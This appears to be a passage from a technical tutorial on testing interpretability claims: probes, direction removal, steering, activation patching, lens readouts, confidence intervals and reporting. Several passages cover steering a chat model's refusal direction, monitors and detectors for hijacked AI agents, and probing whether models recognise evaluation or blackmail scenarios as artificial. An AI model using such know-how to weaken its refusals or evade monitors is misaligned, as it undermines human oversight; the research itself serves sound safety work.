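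Testing whether a network needs a property requires removing that property, but retrained probes could still detect it after one direction was removed. A large drop in performance therefore shows only that later layers relied on that direction. Retraining the probe on the altered activations takes little compute, and Jiang recommends doing it before interpreting any drop.

Jiang then used INLP, removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. These are the results for the transformers, where 0% means no harm and 100% means that the model fell to chance:

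| Task | Directions removed | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 96 on average | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Permutations | 96 on average | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 82.9% | 3.8% |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 93.2% | 58.6% |

The difference between the two columns is good evidence that the models depended on the removed subspaces. The number of directions removed also matters. In the last row, removing 100 random directions already causes most of the drop in performance. Removal was often incomplete. On parity, new probes on the transformer still averaged 65.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

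Jiang contrasts these losses with those from removing a single direction, but reports the single-direction losses inconsistently. They are at most 4.9% for parity and permutations in the main text, but 19% and 32% for parity on two architectures in an appendix. INLP did more damage than removing a single direction on either set of figures, but how much more is uncertain.

In one parity run, INLP at the last layer reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51.4%, but Mamba itself lost no accuracy. In such a model, only a normalisation and an output head follow that layer. Parity may have survived in the length of the vector. Linear probes on the raw vector can miss information stored there, but the normalisation divides by the length, which can put that information into a form the output head can use.

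Projecting out one direction, rather than dozens, can be enough to remove a two-class property. That direction is the difference between the class means. In the toy network, the means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so the projection removes both copies of the property and leaves (0, 0). In general, it gives both classes the same mean. Logistic regression then can't do better on that data than giving every example the same prediction. This is because the slope of its loss at w = 0 is proportional to the difference between the means, and a convex loss is at its minimum where its slope is zero. Information about the property can still survive in nonlinear forms, such as a difference in spread between the classes.

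Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, compared mean projection and LEACE with INLP. Like mean projection, LEACE equalises the class means, but it chooses the projection that changes the activations least on average. In their experiments, both mean projection and LEACE removed information more selectively than INLP, which also makes random changes to the activations. The large performance losses under INLP may therefore be partly due to changes unrelated to the property.

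### Adding a direction

Steering pushes the activation along a direction v instead of removing it:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the intervention, and v is often a difference between class means. In a well-known 2024 example described by Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues took a chat model's average activation on requests it refuses and subtracted its average activation on requests it should answer. Intervening along this direction could strongly change how often the model refused.

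A successful steering experiment shows that the direction can influence the output, but not that the network normally uses it to produce that output. For example, adding the unembedding row for "an" to the last activation makes "an" more likely in almost any text, whether or not the model represents vowel sounds. The evidence is stronger if a direction found from one set of words also switches between "a" and "an" for new words and doesn't change unrelated predictions.

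If steering fails, α may be too small or the layer may be wrong. A probe's weight vector can also be a poor choice of v. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, adding the best probe's direction, (1, −0.9), would push the second coordinate to values unrelated to either class.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* includes a well-controlled example. Its model receives a starting entity and a list of relations and must follow the relations in order, using one on each pass through its layers. The researchers compared each relation token's activation just before use with its activation two passes later. The average difference gave a direction for "not yet used".

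Replacing the activation of the fourteenth relation with its later version made the model skip that relation, and its accuracy on the step fell to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored accuracy to 93.8%, the same as in the unaltered model, while adding a random direction of the same length left it at 9.4%. This is stronger evidence than making a word more likely, because the intervention restored a working computation, and did so at a position beyond the 12-token inputs the model was trained on.

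### Swapping activations between inputs

Patching takes an activation from one run and inserts it into another. Suppose a model continues "Not one hour but half" with "an" and "Not one mile but half" with "a". If A is the first run and B the second, the researcher can replace B's whole activation at "half" with A's, or swap only the part along a probe's direction:

h_B′ = h_B + ((w·h_A − w·h_B) / ‖w‖²) w

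If the output changes from "a" to "an", the inserted values were enough to change it in this context. If the whole activation was swapped, those values could include the identity of "hour" or the phrase "half an hour", so the result would be weak evidence about sound. Swapping only the component along the probe's direction is a more specific test. Using "ounce" as the source also helps, because it starts with a vowel sound but appears in different phrases.

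When patching has no effect, the information may be at another position or layer, or the model may have a second copy that still holds the old value. Nor does success show that the model needs the patched activation. Jiang patched the second-last layer of a 24-layer Mamba model trained on parity, and measured

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the score of the clean run's correct answer. Replacing the activation at a single position recovered 97.5% of the gap, although removing the probe's direction at any layer had cost the model almost nothing. The activation was close to sufficient to determine the answer, but no single direction was necessary. With only one layer left to run, the high recovery is less impressive than it sounds.

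Patching is most convincing when the hypothesis predicts a particular new answer. In a second model from *Beyond the Training Horizon*, the activation at each relation seemed to hold the entity reached so far. The researchers replaced this activation with one from a run that had the same relations but a different starting entity. The hypothesis then predicts which entity the model should reach at every later step.

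After patching at position 5, the next entity matched the prediction in 90.6% of 64 questions, and the final answer, nine steps later, matched in 73.4%. General damage from patching could make the model answer wrongly, but it would seldom produce the predicted entity. Patching at position 12, beyond the training range, gave the predicted next entity in 56.25% of cases.

### Splitting a concept vector

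*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* combines these methods to compare two parts of the same representation. For each concept, Gurnee and colleagues recorded an activation just before Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about {concept}". They subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts and treated the result as the concept's vector.

They then approximated each vector as a sum of 16 Jacobian lens directions, each corresponding to a word the model might output. This sum accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

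To compare the two parts, they asked the model to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and name it. During the run they swapped its choice for another item, for example "soccer" for "rugby". With lens directions v_s and v_t for the two items as the columns of a matrix V, the swap is

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, c contains the amounts of the two directions in h, and c_swapped has those amounts exchanged. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. The replacement was never among the model's ten most likely answers beforehand.

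| What the researchers swapped | Replacement reached the top five outputs |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two items | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors (6–7% of variance) | 59% |
| The rest of the concept vectors | 5% |

When the researchers held the relevant lens coordinates at their normal values in every layer, the last 5% fell to zero, so the remainder had worked only by changing those coordinates later in the network. In another experiment, they added the vectors while the model read a question about whether it noticed an implanted thought. The lens part again made the model report the concept far more often than the remainder did.

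This is strong evidence that the small lens part matters most when the model names a concept, but two features of the design favour that result. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. The lens part is normally about a quarter as long as the rest, so rescaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the rest. The experiment therefore measures the effect per unit of length and doesn't show how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

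Second, lens directions are defined as those that make words more likely on average. After a good fit, the remainder is nearly perpendicular to the directions used, so its average direct effect on those words should be small. Beyond this, the experiment shows that nonlinear and context-specific effects didn't compensate for the small direct effect.

The result also concerns only verbal report, so the remaining 93% could still matter for grammar, style or many other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense even though the word "past" never appeared in the lens readings. The word did appear when they asked the model when the events took place. They also report that when they suppressed the model's lens components, it could still parse its input and write fluently, although it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

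### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce an activation unlike anything the network meets in ordinary use. Suppose the value along a direction is usually about 10 for consonant sounds and 12 for vowel sounds. Projecting the direction out sets it to zero, far from both, and the output may change only because later layers never encountered such a value in training. Setting it to the average of 11 removes the difference without going so far outside the usual range:

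h′ = h − ((w·h − w·m) / ‖w‖²) w

where m is the mean activation. For steering, trying several values of α helps show whether the behaviour changes gradually or the output simply breaks down.

Removing random directions of equal size controls for the effect of disturbing the activation. But many random directions carry little variance, so removing them is a mild test. Jiang also compared probe directions with random directions whose variance was within 20% of the probe directions' variance. The model lost at most 0.4% of its above-chance accuracy when these random directions were removed, so the amount of variance removed can't explain the larger losses from removing probe directions. A direction for an unrelated property is a stricter control, since the network is more likely to use it for something. The earlier experiment on false answers in Minerva removed an unrelated word's direction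 as this control.

Collateral damage is harder to rule out, because one direction can affect several features. If removing the vowel direction changes "an" to "a" but also makes the model worse at arithmetic, the change of article is weaker evidence that the model uses sound to choose the article. Researchers should therefore measure behaviour that the removal shouldn't affect, such as accuracy on text without articles. Elazar and colleagues' test, which gives the correct label back to the model, serves the same purpose, because restoring the label can't repair unrelated damage.

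Patching and steering can also activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this problem in 2024, as described by Jiang and by Barez and colleagues.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for vowel sounds and −1 for consonant sounds, but no later layer reads it. The second is zero in all ordinary text, although later layers would respond if it changed. The network gets the sound by another route, which contributes s = 1 or −1, and its score for "an" over "a" is

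s + 3h₂

The direction (1, 1) predicts the sound perfectly, because the second coordinate is always zero. These are the results of intervening on a run with a consonant sound, where the correct answer is "a":

| Intervention | Activation | Score | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −1 | "a" |
| Patch along (1, 1) from a vowel run | (0, 1) | 2 | "an" |
| Remove (1, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | "an" |
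| Patch the whole activation from a vowel run | (1, 0) | −1 | "a" |

Patching along the direction and removing it both have an effect only because they give the second coordinate a value it never normally has. Patching the whole activation inserts values from a real run and has no effect, so the first two results are not evidence that the network reads the sound there. When a partial patch has a larger effect than the full one, the partial patch may be creating values that don't normally occur.

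Agreement between methods helps only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Here, the partial patch and the removal both use the same badly chosen direction, so their agreement adds little evidence. A better check would be to find the direction again from other data or with a different method. Another would be to hold the suspected route at its normal values during the intervention, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the lens coordinates. In this example, holding the second coordinate at zero would make both effects disappear.

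## Scores, error bars and reporting

A probe can pass all of the checks described so far and still be of little use if the thing it detects is rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe catches 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. A million inputs would give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 90 | 10 |
| 999,900 harmless inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 |

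Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In general, the share of alarms that are right, known as precision, is

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

where p is the share of inputs that are positive and recall is the share of positives that the probe catches.

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or about one in 11,000 harmless inputs. Most test sets are too small to measure such a low rate. If a probe raises no false alarms on 1,000 independent harmless inputs, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.3%, and at that rate only 3% of its alarms would be correct.

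### What each score hides

The failure in this example can't be seen from accuracy alone. The probe is right on 99.0% of inputs, which sounds high, but a program that never raises an alarm is right on 99.99%.

AUROC doesn't change with the share of positives, because it compares one positive with one negative at a time. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) recommends it for this reason when comparing language models that make errors at different rates. But the same feature means that AUROC can't show how many alarms will be right. (The area under the precision-recall curve does depend on the share of positives, and guessing scores exactly that share.)

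AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, including ones nobody would use. Suppose two probes both score 0.8. The first ranks 80% of attacks above all harmless inputs and the other 20% below all of them. The second ranks every attack above 80% of the harmless inputs and below the other 20%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first probe catches 80% of attacks and the second catches none.

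Real monitors show a milder version of this. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that used activations along with observable information had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught only 64% of positives at a cut-off chosen to guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The guarantee requires a cautious cut-off, which lowers recall somewhat. On unseen requests from a second dataset, the actual false-positive rate was 2.1% and the recall was 71%.

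Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what a user needs, but it still leaves out how rare the positives are and which negatives were in the test. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 raised 12.2 false alarms for every true one when 2% of runs were attacks. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. Several detectors in the paper also flagged hard negatives, harmless runs chosen to be difficult, more often than ordinary ones, so their precision depends on the mix of hard and ordinary negatives.

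The data used to choose the cut-off also matters. A second detector in that study had a cut-off meant to catch 80% of attacks, but it caught 68.2% of those in the test data. Choosing the cut-off on the test data would have hidden this shortfall.

### Tokens are not independent examples

Suppose a probe labels each token separately, and a researcher tests it on 100 prompts of 200 tokens each. The probe labels 90% of the 20,000 tokens correctly. If the tokens were independent, the standard error of this accuracy would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20,000), or about 0.2 percentage points.

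But tokens from one prompt share a topic, a style and often a label, and attention copies information between them. The probe therefore tends to be right or wrong on many of them together. If each prompt has m tokens, and the probe's successes on two tokens from the same prompt have correlation ρ, then n tokens are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent examples. With ρ = 0.5, the 20,000 tokens are worth 199, and the standard error is 2.1 points, ten times larger.

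Multiple answers generated from one prompt cause the same problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) estimates that treating the rows in one of its measurements as independent would inflate the effective sample size more than 100-fold.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts gives a more honest interval:

1. Draw 100 prompts at random from the 100 test prompts, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the tokens of each prompt drawn.
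2. Recompute the score.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two probes, one scores both on the same resamples of the data and records the difference each time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* resampled requests and found that adding activations to the observable information raised recall by 8.3 points, with an interval from 4.9 to 11.7.

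Prompts can also be related, for instance when several come from one template. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) handles this by resampling templates first and then items within each template. It had only three or four templates, so it also reports intervals from resampling items alone. With so few templates, neither interval reliably indicates how the result would change with a new template.

The data splits need the same grouping. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one example from a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test example its partner's label. Its accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4%, well below chance, compared with 56% when pairs stayed together. Leaks more often raise the score, which makes them harder to notice.

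### Seeds, training data and unstable neurons

Resampling the test prompts leaves the probe unchanged, so the resulting interval doesn't include variation from training. The random seed should hardly matter for logistic regression with a squared penalty, but it can matter for probes with hidden layers.

Kramár and colleagues resampled their 100 training runs of each probe design, kept the run with the best validation loss each time, and compared the designs on the test data. The rolling-means attention probe beat the mean-pooled linear probe in every comparison, but it beat AlphaEvolve's design only 51% of the time. This procedure captures variation between seeds but not between test prompts.

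The choice of training data can matter far more than either. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) used a language model to write five prompts for generating training examples for each of six test sets. With 590 examples from one prompt, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.004–0.016 between draws. Between the five prompts for one test set, the AUROC differed by up to 0.23. Error bars based on repeated draws from one prompt would therefore miss most of the uncertainty. Similarly, in Noël's study, more test items didn't make up for using a single pair of wordings.

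A probe's score may also be stable while the neurons it relies on are not. This is a particular problem for sparse probes, which use the penalty λ Σ |w_j| to set most weights to exactly zero. A stable score does not show that the network stores the property in the few neurons that remain.

Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the probe needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give the same predictions and the same sparse penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. A squared penalty would be 4, 2 and 4, which favours equal weights. When two neurons have similar but not identical activations, a small change in the data can determine which one the sparse probe keeps.

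Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested an earlier claim that a few neurons indicate when a model is giving a false answer. They had Gemma 3 4B answer each question ten times and kept the questions it got right every time or wrong every time. A sparse probe then selected 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 MLP neurons, depending on the dataset. It detected false answers with an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions but only 0.628 on one set of general questions.

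The selected neurons were much less reliable:

- Of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the probe had left out.
- When the researchers refitted the probe on resampled data, the neurons common to two selections averaged only 45–69% of those in either.
- A squared penalty put at most 25% of the selected neurons among its own top choices.

The probes trained on two of the datasets had no neurons in common, yet the probe trained on one dataset scored 0.809 on the other. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the probes detect a real signal spread over many correlated neurons, and that researchers should test detection and localisation separately.

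The evidence that these particular neurons affect the answers is weaker than the paper suggests. Switching them off lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half as large a drop. The significance test compared switching off the selected neurons only with leaving the model unchanged, not with switching off random neurons.

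### Chance hits in lists of words

A lens produces so many words that some are likely to look relevant by luck. The top 10 tokens at 25 layers fill 250 slots for each token position. If 200 words in a vocabulary of 100,000 would count as relevant, random readouts would give

250 × 200 / 100,000 = 0.5 hits per position.

With independent slots, 39% of positions would have at least one hit, and a 20-token prompt would average ten.

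In real readouts, neighbouring layers often repeat the same words, so hits come in runs. If all 25 layers show the same ten words, the average is still 0.5, but it comes from 2% of positions with 25 hits each. A run like that could easily be mistaken for strong evidence. Some words also rank high in almost any text, and the subject of a prompt brings up related words. For example, "test" may appear in the readout for a prompt about a chemistry lab whether or not the model suspects that someone is testing it.

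The chance calculation is therefore only a rough guide, and the hit rate needs to be compared with the rate on matched control prompts, which have the same subject, length and format but lack the property. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) made this comparison in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They applied the Jacobian lens to 25 layers of Qwen3 8B and counted how many of the top ten tokens were on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words related to falsehood or confusion. In the middle layers, the lens showed an average of 0.534 listed words per layer after a false statement and 0.007 after a true one.

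The list also has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test readouts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used a list of words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a blackmail scenario as artificial. The researchers chose these words from the top 20 lens tokens on the same six prompts. That was reasonable for testing whether removing the corresponding directions changed the model's behaviour. Counting the words on those prompts would be circular, because they were chosen for appearing there.

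Control words are also useful. In another experiment from the same work, the model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers compared the ranks of the listed words with the ranks of words absent from the prompt. When the listed words were unrelated, about six of the words read so far appeared in the top 25 at any given comma, counting a word if it appeared there at any layer. At a single layer, only one or two did, so the reported result needs to include the counting rule.

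Heat maps make it especially easy to select striking results. The viewer used in that research lets a person pin words and colours each layer and position by the pinned word's rank. A 40-token prompt read at 25 layers has 1,000 cells, or 10,000 entries if each cell lists ten words. Someone who pins the most striking of these words will get a convincing picture for many prompts. Such a map is a good illustration, but it is evidence only if a rule set in advance determines the words and prompts. A second map of the same words on a control prompt, with the same colour scale, would show whether the pattern is specific to the first prompt.

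### What a negative result shows

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe didn't find the property at this capture point in this data. The network may still represent the property at another layer or position, or in a form that a probe could find if trained on different labels, as in the Othello example.

An interval shows how much a negative result rules out. In Donnelly and colleagues' study of whether a model recognises a test, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.527 on the Triggers prompts, with an interval from 0.465 to 0.590. That interval is good evidence that the probe is not a strong detector on these prompts, but it could be a weak one.

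Confidence intervals don't account for errors in how activations are recorded. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports a probe on Mistral 7B for which the software had inserted the start token twice. The probe's AUROC was 0.534, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.59, which looks like a clear failure. Fixing the error changed both the chosen layer and the score, but the study had no chance baseline for Mistral and so didn't interpret the new score.

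A positive control helps catch such mistakes. The researcher runs the same code on a property that the activations almost certainly contain, such as the identity of the current token. Adding a small artificial signal to the positive examples also shows how strong a signal must be for the probe to detect it.

Sutradhar and Roger had a positive control for their lens. They trained Qwen3 8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true, after which the lens showed almost no words for falsehood there (0.013 per layer). Refitting the lens on the trained models gave the same result, and false statements outside the tag still produced 0.31 to 0.34 such words per layer, so training had not stopped the lens from registering falsehood.

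It is less clear that a low reading means the model believes the statement. The readings didn't initially predict which false statements the model would keep defending when a user objected (AUROC 0.47). They predicted this only after further training (AUROC 0.79).

### What to report

A detail as small as the prompt format can decide whether a result holds up. Noël compared a published score for Qwen2.5 0.5B with the scores of scrambled directions. The published score was 2.07 standard deviations above the scrambled directions' average with one prompt format and 0.18 with another, and the released code didn't record which format had produced the published score.

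The number of configurations tried matters for baselines as well as for probes. Donnelly and colleagues' Activation Oracle had a median AUROC of 0.632 in the best of 18 versions. Without the oracle's special training, the model scored 0.362 in that same version and 0.580 in its own best of 18. The training therefore looks much more valuable when both models are compared at the oracle's best version than when each is compared at its own.

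| What to state | Error it exposes |
|---|---|
| Exact capture point, library version and prompt format | Reading the wrong vector, or text the model wasn't meant to receive |
| Rule for choosing the layer and token position | Reporting the luckiest layer |
| Data splits, and what stays together in them | Near-copies of training examples in the test set |
| Baselines: text only, untrained network, most common label | Crediting the network's computation with what the input already reveals |
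| Controls: control tasks and selectivity for probes, matched prompts and a fixed word list for lenses | Memorisation by the probe, or chance hits |
| Intervals, and whether they cover prompts, seeds or training sets | Counting related tokens as independent, or ignoring variation from training |
| Cut-off, and the share of positives expected in use | A high AUROC with mostly false alarms |
| Number of probes, layers, word lists and settings tried | A good score that comes from a long search |
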